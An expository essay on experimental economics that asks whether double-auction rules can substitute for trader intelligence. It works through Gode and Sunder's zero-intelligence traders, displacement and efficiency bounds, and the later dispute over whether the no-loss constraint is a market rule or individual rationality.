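# Can Rules Substitute for Intelligence? Market and Organisational Institutions, Simple Agents and Groups of AI Agents

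## Markets, rules and what it would mean for rules to replace intelligence

Every market has rules about who may name a price, who hears it and when a deal becomes binding. Economists call such a set of rules an institution, and they have long asked how much of a market's success comes from the institution and how much from the skill of the traders. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with computer programs that named prices at random, barred only from offers that would lose them money. The programs still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that a market's rules can partly substitute for the intelligence of its members. Economists have argued over the experiment and its interpretation ever since, and the question now matters in practice because software agents built on large language models have begun to negotiate, set prices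 and bid.

### Environment, institution and behaviour

The vocabulary for this argument comes largely from Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for his laboratory experiments on markets. In his prize lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics*, Smith (2002) divides a market into three parts. The environment is the collection of values that defines the possible gains from trade. The institution is the messages traders may send, the rules for exchanging them, and the rules that turn them into contracts. Behaviour is the messages traders choose to send, given the environment and the institution.

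We will use one small example from here on. Three buyers each want one unit of a good, and the most they would pay is 10, 8 and 5. Three sellers each have one unit, and parting with it costs them 2, 4 and 7. Those six numbers are the environment. The institution determines whether the six people haggle in pairs or shout prices across a room. Behaviour is what each person does within it, such as whether the buyer who would pay up to 10 opens with a bid of 3 or 9.

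In an ordinary market nobody can observe the environment, since a buyer's true value is in the buyer's head. Experimenters get round this by setting the values themselves. In the method described by Smith (1980) in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, the experimenter promises a buyer a fixed sum for each unit bought, and the buyer keeps the difference between that sum and the price. As long as people prefer more money to less, a buyer who can redeem a unit for 10 will treat it as worth 10. The experimenter can then hold the environment constant and change only the rules. Smith concedes that the control is imperfect, because subjects may find trading tiresome or care what others earn. Experimenters therefore make the rewards large relative to the effort and keep each person's payoffs private.

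### The continuous double auction

Most of the experiments on rules and intelligence use one institution, the continuous double auction, which also underlies most of the world's large stock and commodity exchanges. "Double" means that both sides name prices: buyers post bids and sellers post asks. "Continuous" means that a trade happens the moment a bid and an ask are compatible, with no wait for everyone to finish. A computerised version appears in Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, where language models take the traders' seats. At any moment there is at most one standing bid, the highest so far, and one standing ask, the lowest so far. A new bid can then do one of three things:

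- If it is at or below the standing bid, it has no effect.
- If it lies between the standing bid and the standing ask, it becomes the new standing bid.
- If it meets or exceeds the standing ask, a trade occurs at once, at the price of the ask, and both traders leave the market for that round.

The same holds for asks, with the directions reversed.

The six traders might trade as follows. The buyer with a value of 10 bids 3, and the seller with a cost of 7 asks 9. The seller with a cost of 4 then asks 6.50, and the first buyer accepts. Next, the buyer with a value of 8 bids 5.50, which the buyer with a value of 5 cannot beat without bidding above his value. The seller with a cost of 2 accepts the 5.50. The remaining buyer has a value of 5 and the remaining seller has a cost of 7, so no price suits both.

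### Surplus, efficiency and displacement

The surplus from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The price doesn't affect the surplus, because any increase in price takes from the buyer exactly what it gives to the seller. In the run just described, the two trades have values of 10 and 8 and costs of 4 and 2, so the total surplus is 12. This is the largest surplus possible, since a third trade would have a value of 5 and a cost of 7, reducing the total by 2. Allocative efficiency is the surplus realised as a share of the largest surplus possible, which here is 12 out of 12, or 100%.

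Competitive equilibrium is the price and quantity at which the amount buyers want equals the amount sellers offer. At a price of 6, two buyers want a unit and two sellers will sell one. The same is true at any price between 5 and 7, so the theory predicts two trades somewhere in that range. The four people who trade in the efficient allocation are the intramarginal traders. The buyer with a value of 5 and the seller with a cost of 7 are extramarginal, and total gains are highest when they do not trade.

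Extramarginal traders can still trade at a profit. Suppose the buyer with a value of 5 meets the seller with a cost of 2 early on and they settle at 3. The buyer with a value of 8 then pays 6 to the seller with a cost of 4, and the buyer with a value of 10 pays 8 to the seller with a cost of 7. All six traders make a profit, but the surplus is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 out of a possible 12, so efficiency is 83 per cent. The low-value buyer took a low-cost unit that one of the other buyers should have had, and that buyer had to trade with the high-cost seller instead. This is displacement, in which an extramarginal trader takes the place of an intramarginal one and total gains fall although no individual loses money.

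| Who trades | Surplus | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers 10 and 8, sellers 2 and 4 | 12 | 100% |
| All six | 10 | 83% |
| Buyers 10 and 5, sellers 2 and 4 | 9 | 75% |
| Buyer 10 and seller 2 only | 8 | 67% |

A market can therefore fall short by producing either too many trades or too few, so the number of trades does not measure its performance.

### From Hayek's question to Smith's classroom

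Anyone who sees all six numbers can work out the efficient allocation in a few seconds, but nobody in a real market sees them all. Friedrich Hayek made this the central problem of economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the facts a planner would need never exist in one place. They are scattered among many people as fragments that often contradict each other, such as the knowledge that a machine is idle or that a ship has room in its hold. He asked how a society can use knowledge that no single person has.

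Hayek's answer was the price system. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and users everywhere economise without learning which mine closed or why. He was impressed by "how little the individual participants need to know" to do the right thing. But the example starts from a price that already reflects the shortage. It leaves open how traders who each know one number arrive at such a price, and under which rules they would fail to.

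Edward Chamberlin, an economist at Harvard, ran experimental markets with his students and published the results in 1948. *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002) describes the procedure. Each student received a card with a value or a cost, walked about the room, and bargained with one person at a time. Chamberlin wrote each agreed price on the blackboard for everyone to see, but students heard only the current offers made to them. In 39 of 46 sessions the students made more trades than competitive equilibrium predicts, and they never made fewer. The average price was usually below equilibrium, which Chamberlin could not explain, according to *Chamberlin's Experimental Markets Revisited* (Berczi, 1979). The excess trades are easier to understand because they are the visible effect of displacement. Chamberlin concluded that economists had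 assumed their imaginary traders knew the equilibrium, when only the economist knows it.

Smith had taken part in the exercise as a student. In 1955 he decided that Chamberlin had picked the wrong rules, because an experiment meant to show that competitive equilibrium is out of reach should use the institution most favourable to it. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962), he kept the cards but made two changes. Traders called out their bids and asks to the whole room, and they traded over several periods in a row, with everyone's value or cost restored at the start of each.

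Eight of his ten tests, including the first, showed a strong tendency towards equilibrium. In the first test, 11 buyers held values from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and 11 sellers held costs over the same range, so the equilibrium was six trades at a price of $2.00. Average prices over five periods were $1.80, $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03. The spread of prices around $2.00 shrank from 11.8 per cent of that price to 3.5 per cent. Some displacement remained in the fourth period, when there were seven trades involving one extramarginal buyer and one extramarginal seller. Calculated from the card values, efficiency in that period was at most 93 per cent.

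Students with private numbers thus did badly under one set of rules and well under another. The rules may explain the difference, but Smith changed two things at once, introducing both public quotation and repetition. He thought repetition essential and could not imagine a market approaching equilibrium without some such chance to learn. His table lets us roughly separate the two effects. In the opening period of every test, before anyone could learn from an earlier one, the number of trades was within one of the prediction, but prices were sometimes far off. Public quotation may therefore have corrected Chamberlin's excess volume more or less immediately, while prices needed repetition to settle. Smith and Chamberlin used different values and costs, so this evidence is only suggestive.

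Test 8 comes closer to a controlled comparison because it used the same people and the same cards throughout. For four periods only sellers could call out prices, and by the third and fourth the average price had fallen to $2.12, against an equilibrium of $2.25. Smith then let buyers call out prices too, and the averages over the next two periods were $2.23 and $2.29. This was one group over six periods, and Smith asked for more experiments before anyone relied on the result. Attanasi, Centorrino and Moscati (2016) later ran a more direct test in *Over-the-counter markets vs. double auctions*, comparing electronic versions of pairwise bargaining and the double auction. They found that bargaining was less efficient and produced too few trades, whereas Chamberlin had found too many. The claim that private haggling works less well seems well supported, but how it fails varies between experiments.

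Traders' behaviour also affected prices, even when the rules stayed the same. In Test 4 every seller had the same cost of $3.10, which was also the equilibrium price, and the sellers held out for about 20 cents more. The profits in that test were imaginary. When Smith repeated the design with real money, including a small payment for each completed trade, every trade took place at $3.10 by the third period.

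### Three senses of substitution

In his prize lecture, Smith calls efficiency "necessarily a joint product" of the rules and the behaviour of agents. We can write efficiency, the share of possible surplus realised, as a function E(rules, agents). Efficiency also depends on the environment, which this notation holds fixed. Chamberlin's and Smith's classroom markets had different rules, while Gode and Sunder changed the agents by replacing people with random programs. "Rules can substitute for intelligence" is a claim about the shape of E, and at least three shapes are consistent with it.

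The rules set a **floor** if they guarantee some minimum whatever the agents do, meaning that E(rules, agents) is at least some level L for every agent in a stated class.

**Trade-off.** Better rules make up for weaker agents: E(better rules, weaker agents) is at least as high as E(worse rules, stronger agents).

**Independence.** The agents make no difference: under given rules, E takes the same value for every agent in the class.

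The high efficiency of markets with random traders is not a floor, because more intelligent traders can do more damage. Suppose the three sellers in the example agree to refuse anything under 9.50. Only the buyer with a value of 10 can pay that, so only one trade takes place and efficiency is at most 67 per cent. If the seller with a cost of 2 makes the sale at 9.50, the sellers earn 7.50 between them, against 6 in an equilibrium at a price of 6. Random sellers would have made the market more efficient, because they would sooner or later have named an acceptable price.

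A floor on efficiency can also depend more on the environment than on the rules. If the six traders continue until no remaining buyer values the good above a remaining seller's cost, the surplus must be either 12 or 10, so efficiency cannot fall below 83 per cent. In the first of the 1962 tests, the same condition does not guarantee any surplus. As Smith pointed out, the buyer with the $3.25 card could trade with the seller with the $3.25 card, the $3.00 buyer with the $3.00 seller, and so on down the list. Everyone would then trade without a loss, but the total surplus would be zero.

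Evidence for a trade-off between rules and intelligence has to come from a design that varies both. Suppose, with invented figures, that random programs reach 60 per cent efficiency when they haggle and 85 in a double auction, while people reach 80 and 98. The programs in the auction then beat the people who haggle, which is a trade-off. It is not independence, because people still do better than programs in the auction. These figures can't establish a floor either, because neither group includes the colluding sellers. Chamberlin and Smith tested only people. Attanasi, Centorrino and Manzoni (2020), in *Zero-Intelligence vs. Human Agents*, set out to test all four combinations of trader and institution, using random programs and 6,400 students.

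Independence is the most demanding of the three and in one respect the least interesting, because a rule can achieve it with a mediocre result. An official who ordered all six people to trade would obtain a surplus of 10 every time, however intelligent they were. Independence would be perfect and the floor would be 83 per cent efficiency, but ordinary people do better in an auction. Equal scores from two kinds of agent also would not establish independence for a third. Struski and colleagues studied language models under double-auction rules, with the card values of the first 1962 test. The models did not fully converge on the equilibrium, and their efficiency differed from one model to the next. That counts against independence for agents of this kind, but the study did not vary the rules, so it did not test the trade-off.

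## Random traders in a double auction, and why they do well

Economists suspected long before 1993 that a market could be orderly without clever participants. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that a firm cannot know in advance which decision will bring the most profit, and that economic theory need not assume that it can. Firms that happen to make money survive and the others close, so the survivors look much like firms that planned well. He imagined drivers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, although no driver knew where the petrol was.

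Alchian's argument relies on the market eliminating failures over time. Gary Becker's model in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) doesn't need this selection. Suppose a household divides an income of m between bread, at a price of p a loaf, and everything else. It can buy at most m/p loaves. Becker assumed that the household was equally likely to choose any point on its budget line (the combinations of purchases that use up the whole income). Its purchase of bread is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to m/p loaves, with an average of m/(2p).

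With an income of 120 and a price of 2, a household that chooses at random can buy up to 60 loaves and buys 30 on average. At a price of 3 it can buy up to 40, and the average is 20. A single household may well buy more bread after the price rises, but over thousands of households these random differences average out. Total demand then falls as the price goes up, just as textbooks predict for people who choose carefully. It falls because the higher price puts the largest purchases out of reach, even though no household has reacted to the price. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) quotes Becker's conclusion that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational".

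Becker's households face a price set outside the model. He assumed Walrasian tâtonnement, an imaginary procedure in which an auctioneer calls out prices and adjusts them until supply equals demand before anyone trades. This leaves Hayek's problem unsolved. The 1993 experiment combined Becker's random choice with the double auction Smith had used in his classroom.

### One line of code

Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the experiment grew out of a course on program trading he designed at Carnegie Mellon University. The press and most investigators had blamed the 1987 stock market crash on program trading, in which computers buy and sell by algorithm. Sunder was sceptical because he thought programs that imitate human traders should produce the same results, only faster. He and Gode extended his market software so that both people and programs could trade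 on it.

In a 1989 session, six buyers and six sellers, most of them MBA students, traded by keyboard. Buyers could see only their own values, and sellers only their own costs. One seller, for instance, could sell up to six units, the first costing $34 and the second $46. Supply and demand crossed between $82 and $86, and prices quickly settled in the low eighties, as was expected by then.

Sunder next asked the students to write programs to trade in their place. The twelve programs had little in common with one another, or with the way the students had traded by hand. Prices started near $100, the midpoint of the permitted $0 to $200, and then moved into the equilibrium range. But they stayed volatile, and the programs made many more offers for each trade than the students had.

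The students wanted to compete against a program written by their teacher, so he and Gode wrote one with a single line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, with every price equally likely. A buyer bid a random price between $0 and its value. The program had no memory and no strategy for getting a good deal.

Twelve copies of this program traded with one another. Prices fluctuated more than in either of the earlier markets but ended up near equilibrium. Efficiency was more surprising, at about 99 per cent, practically the same as for the students. Sunder and Gode assumed they had made a programming mistake and spent months looking for it. They found many mistakes, but none that explained the result. When they presented it at a conference at the University of Arizona, some of the audience suggested that it might be an accident of the particular values and costs,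 so they ran more simulations.

### People, constrained programs and unconstrained programs

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, published the results. They used five different sets of values and costs, with twelve traders in each market, and compared three kinds of trader. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*:

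- Graduate students of business traded as they saw fit, for four minutes at a time.
- Constrained zero-intelligence traders drew whole numbers at random from 1 to 200, but could not bid above their value or ask below their cost.
- Unconstrained zero-intelligence traders drew from the whole range of 1 to 200, whatever the unit was worth to them or cost them.

The two kinds of program traded for 30 seconds, and the computer chose at random which of them would make the next offer. The other rules were the same for everyone. Each trade took place at the price of the earlier of the two offers and cancelled all other standing offers. Buyers with several units had to trade the most valuable first, and sellers the cheapest first.

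Across the five environments, the students and the constrained programs both came close to 99 per cent efficiency. Ladley reports that the unconstrained programs reached no more than about 90 per cent, and their prices showed no tendency to settle.

Markets of students and markets of constrained programs were almost equally efficient, although only the students could remember, plan and try to make money. The no-loss constraint, the only difference between the constrained and unconstrained programs, raised efficiency by at least nine percentage points. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency in a double auction "derives largely from its structure, independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning". They counted the no-loss constraint as part of that structure, which critics have disputed ever since.

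Their subtitle, *Market as a Partial Substitute for Individual Rationality*, is a weaker claim than that sentence, because a partial substitute is compatible with a trade-off in which intelligence still helps. "Independent of" is the strongest of the three senses of substitution, and the evidence for it is that two kinds of trader scored nearly the same. Scores are more likely to be close when random programs capture 99 per cent of the surplus than if they captured 70, because intelligent traders can then add almost nothing, at least by this measure. The experiment therefore shows that these particular markets did not need intelligence to be efficient. It is weaker evidence of how much intelligence would add in a market where random traders do badly.

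### How traders who ignore their losses score at all

Ninety per cent seems high for programs that will pay 180 for something worth 40 to them, but most of that result is due to the environment.

An unconstrained trader's offers do not depend on its value or cost. If there is enough time and the two sides have equal numbers of units, every unit will therefore change hands. Total surplus is then the sum of all the values minus the sum of all the costs, no matter who trades with whom. In the six-trader example, this is 23 − 13 = 10 out of a possible 12, so unconstrained trading is 83 per cent efficient.

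The missing 2 is the loss on the extramarginal pair. More generally, if S is the largest possible surplus and L is the loss from also trading all the extramarginal units, efficiency is 1 − L/S. If the third seller's cost were 20 instead of 7, L would be 15 and efficiency would be −25 per cent.

An unconstrained market can therefore score well or terribly under the same rules. A high score means that there were few extramarginal units, or that they were close to profitable. Prices in such a market carry no information, because the programs would draw the same random offers whatever the good was worth.

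### Why repeated offers help

In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?*, Gode and Sunder (1997) identified three ways a market can lose surplus: traders may agree to loss-making trades, they may fail to agree on profitable ones, or extramarginal traders may displace intramarginal ones.

The no-loss constraint rules out loss-making trades by definition, but it can't explain the 99 per cent by itself. Smith's pairing of equal cards showed that a market can waste its whole surplus without anyone losing money. An explanation also has to show why random traders rarely end up in pairs like those.

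The simplest market has one buyer, whose value is 1, and one seller, whose cost is 0. In each round, both name a random price between 0 and 1, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. By symmetry, this happens half the time. If they fail, they can draw again, so the probability that they have traded within k rounds is 1 − (1/2)^k, which is 75 per cent after two rounds, 97 per cent after five and 99.9 per cent after ten. The traders learn nothing between rounds, so the probability rises only because they can keep trying.

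Pairs with less to gain need more patience. Suppose the buyer's value is v, the seller's cost is c and the highest permitted price is M. For a trade, the bid has to land above c, which has probability (v − c)/v, and the ask has to land below v, which has probability (v − c)/(M − c). When both happen, the bid is the higher of the two half the time. Multiplying gives the chance of a trade in any one round:

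(v − c)² / (2v(M − c))

Here are the chances for the six traders in the running example, with a highest permitted price of 10:

| | Seller with cost 2 | Seller with cost 4 | Seller with cost 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with value 10 | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| Buyer with value 8 | 28% | 17% | 2% |
| Buyer with value 5 | 11% | 2% | 0% |

The buyer and the seller who have the most to gain from each other agree in two meetings out of five. The buyer at 8 and the seller at 7, whose trade would create a surplus of only 1, agree in about one meeting in 48. So the most valuable trades tend to happen early, before those traders have had much chance to trade with worse partners. The no-loss constraint and the random draw produce this sorting without an auction. A buyer with a high value draws from a wider range, so it bids more on average.

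The same formula explains why a market of random traders has to stay open for a while. On the range of 0 to 200, a buyer with a value of 90 and a seller with a cost of 80 have a less than half a per cent chance of trading in each round. If they were the only two traders, the probability that they had traded would be 37 per cent after 100 rounds and 99 per cent after 1,000. A computer can easily make a thousand offers. People cannot, and presumably they use intelligence partly to trade after fewer offers. The loss from closing early is limited, however, because the pairs who have yet to trade mostly have little to gain.

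### Why extramarginal traders rarely get in the way

Displacement is harder to deal with than slow agreement, because more rounds do not undo it. An extramarginal buyer could in principle resell the unit to someone who values it more, but experimenters rule out resale, and in ordinary markets resale is often costly. The rules can, however, make displacement less likely.

Sunder's account starts with a simpler institution than the double auction, a sealed-bid sale of one unit that costs the seller nothing. One buyer values the unit at 1, and n others value it at a lower amount, b. If a low-value buyer gets it, the loss of surplus is 1 − b. Without prices, the seller might draw a name from a hat, and the chance that a low-value buyer displaces the high-value one would be n/(n + 1). When n is large, this is almost certain to happen, and if b is also close to 0, almost the whole surplus is lost.

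Now let each buyer submit a random bid between 0 and their value, and let the highest bid win. If there are very many low-value buyers, one of them is almost sure to bid close to b. The high-value buyer wins only with a bid above b, which has probability 1 − b. Displacement therefore has probability b and costs 1 − b, and the expected loss is:

b × (1 − b)

This reaches its maximum of 1/4 when b is 1/2, so average efficiency is at least 75 per cent, whatever the low-value buyers think the unit is worth.

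With a limited number of low-value buyers, their highest bid averages b × n/(n + 1), so the expected loss shrinks by the same factor n/(n + 1). With nine of them, the comparison looks like this:

| Value to the nine other buyers | Efficiency with a draw from a hat | Chance of displacement when the highest bid wins | Efficiency when the highest bid wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 9% | 92% |
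| 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 81% | 92% |

In the last row the wrong buyer usually wins, but little is lost because she values the unit almost as much as the right buyer does. In the first row a win by the wrong buyer would waste nearly all the possible gain, but she can rarely bid enough to win. The core of the 1997 explanation is that larger losses are less likely. Sunder points out that this holds for the market as a whole even though no trader weighs the profit from an offer against its chance of being accepted.

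The 75 per cent bound is an average over many sales, and it depends on buyers drawing their bids uniformly from all those that cannot make a loss. Suppose b is 1/2 and the high-value buyer always bids a third of her value. She never makes a loss and her bids are less random than before, but in a large crowd she is outbid every time and efficiency is 50 per cent. The bound therefore does not hold for all agents who obey the no-loss constraint.

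### What each rule adds

A double auction differs from the sealed-bid sale in several ways. Sunder examines the rules one at a time to see what each contributes when the traders are random.

Price priority, which ranks higher bids ahead of lower bids and lower asks ahead of higher asks, puts extramarginal traders at a disadvantage only because offers are binding. If buyers could walk away from a winning bid, they could bid any amount, and the ranking of bids would not show who valued the unit most. Together, binding offers and price priority raise the lower bound on expected efficiency from 0 to 75 per cent.

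Efficiency rises again when sellers also name prices. Gode and Sunder analysed a synchronised double auction, in which everyone makes an offer before the highest bid meets the lowest ask. Their model has one buyer with a value of 1, one seller with a cost of 0, and an unlimited supply of extramarginal buyers and sellers. The lowest expected efficiency, across all extramarginal values and costs, is 81 per cent. This is higher than in the sealed-bid sale because an extramarginal buyer must now meet the intramarginal seller's ask as well as outbid the intramarginal buyer in the same round.

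The 81 per cent bound holds only if the auction runs for repeated rounds. If it closes after the first round, the bound is 50 per cent, the same as for the lone buyer and seller who get a single try.

Price priority has very little effect unless offers accumulate before anyone trades. If a seller takes the first bid that arrives, a later, higher bid makes no difference, and the chance of displacement goes back to n/(n + 1), as with the hat. For this reason Sunder expects a synchronised auction to be more efficient than a continuous one, though a continuous auction finds a price sooner.

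| Rules in force | Lower bound on expected efficiency with random traders |
|---|---|
| One unit among many buyers, no prices | 0% |
| Binding bids, highest bid wins | 75% |
| Synchronised double auction, one round | 50% |
| Synchronised double auction, repeated rounds | 81% |

The sealed-bid sale always ends in a trade because any bid covers a cost of zero, whereas a random ask may be one that no buyer meets. The drop from 75 to 50 per cent in the third row is therefore not a sign that sellers' asks do harm.

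Publishing the offers also helps, according to Sunder, because it lets intramarginal traders outbid the others more quickly. Random traders don't use market information, so they can't benefit from this directly. Their benefit presumably comes from the rule that a new bid must beat the standing one, which shuts out low-value buyers.

A calculation with the six traders shows roughly how much the matching rule contributes on its own. In the first case, two traders meet at random in each round, with one bid and one ask, until no profitable trade is left. If they draw their prices as in the earlier table, they reach the full surplus of 12 in 56 per cent of runs, and average efficiency is 93 per cent. When the same traders use a synchronised double auction, where only the highest bid and the lowest ask can meet, they reach the full surplus in 80 per cent of runs, and average efficiency rises to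 97 per cent. The improvement is entirely due to the rule, since the traders choose prices in the same way in both cases. It is modest because this environment already guarantees such traders at least 83 per cent efficiency.

The theory's bound of 81 per cent is below the 99 per cent reached in the simulations partly because it describes the worst case, with a single worthwhile trade and an unlimited number of extramarginal traders who might displace it. Sunder notes that the shortfall shrinks when there are fewer extramarginal traders. In a market of twelve traders with several units each, the surplus is spread over many worthwhile trades, so a mistake near the margin loses only a small part of the total. The bound also applies to the synchronised auction, which Gode and Sunder chose because it was easier to analyse. Their 1993 markets matched offers as they arrived, so fewer offers accumulated.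 The theory helps explain the simulation results but doesn't guarantee them.

### From the experiment to a general claim

Other economists soon drew wider conclusions from these markets. By April 2021 the 1993 paper had 569 citations in the Social Sciences Citation Index, according to Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. Among the endorsements they collect is one from 1996 by Preston McAfee and John McMillan, who wrote that well-designed rules can bring a market close to efficiency even if the traders cannot calculate what is in their interest. That is a statement about markets in general, and Gode and Sunder's simulations support it only with the help of further assumptions. The full argument needs five premises:

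1. **Random traders reach near-human efficiency.** In a double auction, programs that choose their offers at random and never offer at a loss realise about as much of the surplus as people do. This is the experimental finding, and the reasoning about repeated offers and displacement explains why it is not a fluke.

2. **The no-loss constraint belongs to the rules.** Gode and Sunder regard it as a budget constraint that the market itself imposes, since traders who buy or sell at a loss could not settle their accounts. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that it describes the behaviour of the traders. If they are right, the programs had some intelligence after all, and the large gap between constrained and unconstrained programs measures what it was worth.

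3. **Efficiency is the outcome that matters.** Allocative efficiency adds up the gains and ignores who receives them. It also ignores the prices along the way, and whether prices really converge in these simulations is a separate dispute. Someone who cares about a fair division or a stable price could accept the first two premises and still want intelligent traders.

4. **The result survives changes of rules and environment.** The 1993 experiment covered five sets of values and costs under one version of the double auction, which cancelled every standing offer after each trade. Sunder holds that the finding extends to several linked markets, though he reports that efficiency declines when traders can hold inventories between them.

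5. **The result survives more capable agents.** If the rules do the work, efficiency should remain high when traders can remember, plan and look for an advantage. The business students are evidence for this, and so to some extent are the twelve student programs, which reached the equilibrium price range by very different strategies. Neither group had much opportunity to learn how to exploit the rules, as the colluding sellers in the six-trader example do.

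If all five claims are true, rules can substitute for intelligence. Without the last two, this conclusion holds only for random programs and ordinary people in markets much like the experimental ones of 1993.

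## Whether the ban on loss-making offers is a rule or a piece of intelligence

Under the second premise, the no-loss constraint is one of the market's rules, so the market explains the gap between the constrained and unconstrained programs. That explanation holds only if a market can enforce the constraint.

Gode and Sunder treated the constraint as a rule of the market because traders who bought or sold at a loss could not have settled their accounts. They wrote that "the market forbade traders to buy or sell at a loss", in a passage quoted in *The Edgeworth exchange formulation of bargaining models and market experiments* (Gjerstad and Shachat, 2002).

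### What an exchange can check

Gjerstad and Shachat base their objection on the difference between the money a buyer has, M, and what the good is worth to her, v. An exchange has good reason to require her bid, b, to be no higher than M, because otherwise she may be unable to pay. But the programs obeyed a different condition, that b is no higher than v. The first condition guarantees the second only if no buyer has more money than the good is worth to her.

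Suppose the buyer with a value of 5 arrives with 20 in cash, bids 9 and wins. She pays in full and leaves with 11 in cash and a good worth 5 to her, so she is 4 worse off. Since the seller has been paid, the exchange has no reason to stop her, and it could not do so anyway because only she knows what the good is worth to her. Gjerstad and Shachat say that enforcing the ban would require interrogating buyers about their values, searching them for extra cash and confiscating it. Even then, a buyer could lie about her value.

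The payment argument is even weaker for sellers. A seller who already holds the good can hand it over at any price. A seller who has to buy materials first might fail to settle, but only if he has no other money.

A total budget also may not prevent losses when a buyer wants several units. If she values a first unit at 10 and a second at 6, a budget equal to her total value would be 16, and she could spend all of it on the first unit, at a loss of 6. To rule out a loss, the limit has to apply to each unit separately, so it depends on her values rather than on how much money she has.

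Tubaro describes an experiment with a real settlement rule, published by Kagel, Harstad and Levin in 1987. They gave each bidder a starting balance and allowed bids above value. They added gains to the balance, subtracted losses, and excluded anyone whose balance ran out. Enforcing such a rule requires only a record of gains and losses. It removes persistent losers, much as Alchian's market removes failing firms, but it doesn't make anyone bid sensibly. If the reckless bidder is the buyer with a value of 10, the market loses the buyer who values the good most.

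Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the constraint is individual rationality, meaning that an agent attempts only trades that leave her at least as well off as before. If a buyer's wellbeing is her money plus the value of what she owns, she has M before the trade and M − b + v after paying b for a unit she values at v. She is therefore at least as well off exactly when b ≤ v. M cancels out, so the condition doesn't depend on her budget.

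Hayek's problem points to the same conclusion. Unconstrained programs ignore their private values when they make offers, so those values reach the market only through the no-loss constraint. An exchange can rank offers and make them binding, but information about the values has to come from whoever holds them.

### Neither part works alone

Gjerstad and Shachat go further and call individual rationality "necessary and sufficient" for a Pareto optimal allocation, one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Sufficiency is too strong a claim, because in Smith's pairing of equal cards nobody makes a loss, yet the total surplus is zero. Gjerstad and Shachat acknowledge in their 2002 paper that displacement without resale leaves a market short of the optimum.

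That paper also shows how an auction that sells one unit at a time can block a good trade. In a simplified version, a seller owns a matching pair of chairs and needs at least 8 for both, or 6 for one alone because that breaks up the set. A buyer would pay up to 5 for one chair and 9 for both. Selling the pair would create a gain of 1, but no trade happens because selling the first chair alone would leave one of them worse off. Gjerstad and Shachat rely on a 1975 theorem by Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter that random no-loss proposals eventually reach a Pareto optimum, but the theorem assumes a trading procedure without this one-unit limit. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* gives another case in which the no-loss constraint is not enough, because traders no longer redraw their offers as they did in the 1993 auction.

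The sealed-bid sale from the previous section shows why it is so hard to divide the credit. One buyer values the unit at 1 and nine others value it at 0.1. Average efficiency depends on how they bid and on how the seller picks the winner:

| | First bid to arrive wins | Highest bid wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random bids between 0 and 1 | 19% | 19% |
| Random bids between 0 and own value | 19% | 92% |

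Neither the no-loss constraint nor price priority adds anything by itself. Without price priority, the seller never compares the bids, and without the no-loss constraint, the bids are unrelated to the buyers' values. Together they add 73 percentage points, and there is no sensible way to say how many of those points are due to the traders.

The value of the constraint also varies with the environment. In the six-trader example, unconstrained traders reach 83 per cent efficiency, so the constraint can add at most 17 points. If the third seller's cost is 20 instead of 7, unconstrained traders fall to −25 per cent, while traders who avoid losses and continue until no profitable trade is left reach at least 58 per cent. The gap of about nine points in the 1993 experiment therefore does not show how much avoiding losses adds to efficiency in general.

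### Improving without maximising

Tubaro agrees that the constraint describes the traders, and asks how much rationality it requires. She compares the programs with the consumers described in the 1840s by Jules Dupuit, a French civil engineer who studied what people would pay for public works. Dupuit's consumers never pay more than a thing is worth to them, but they don't look for the best price, so they improve their utility (their wellbeing as they judge it) without maximising it.

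The constrained programs do the same. A program with a value of 10 is as likely to bid 9.90 as 0.10, and it may take a profit of 0.10 when waiting a little would have earned it 4. The programs avoid losses but don't try to get a larger gain rather than a smaller one, so Gjerstad and Shachat's 2002 claim that they seek profits seems too strong.

Tubaro also objects to Gjerstad and Shachat's proof. They derive each trader's utility function from the experimental values by assuming that the trader maximises it, and she thinks this brings back the perfect rationality that the experiment had removed. Her objection applies to how they construct the function, but not to the comparison between M − b + v and M, which holds equally for a trader who bids at random. The two sides nearly agree about the constraint itself, although Gjerstad and Shachat add that traders need to do some learning for prices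 to converge, since prices vary about five times as much among these programs as among people.

Tubaro finds a second piece of hidden rationality in the requirement that traders with several units buy the most valuable first and sell the cheapest first. The economist John Duffy pointed out in 2006 that the rules of a double auction do not imply this order. In Dupuit's example of a household buying water, the first two hectolitres, for personal use, are worth at least 50 francs each. Water for scrubbing the house is worth 20, for the garden 10, for the pond 5 and for the fountain 1. If water costs less than a franc, a household could fill the fountain before buying any for personal use without making a loss on any unit, but the required order prevented the programs from making that kind of mistake.

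The order also makes displacement less likely. Gode and Sunder (2003) explain in *Double Auction Dynamics* that it leaves few extramarginal units on offer at the start of trading, when they could do the most harm. But the order isn't essential to the result. Tubaro notes that in 1993 Gode and Sunder also found high efficiency when each trader had only one unit.

### How weak the condition is

Sunder himself now describes the no-loss condition as a form of individual rationality. He defends it as so weak that it is "almost indistinguishable from the budget or settlement constraints" that markets impose. But he also assumes that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses", and he observes that being free to refuse an offer doesn't help a buyer who doesn't know which offers to refuse. In their 2003 paper, Gode and Sunder list loss avoidance under trader behaviour, not under market rules. This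 is a retreat from their 1993 position, at least in wording.

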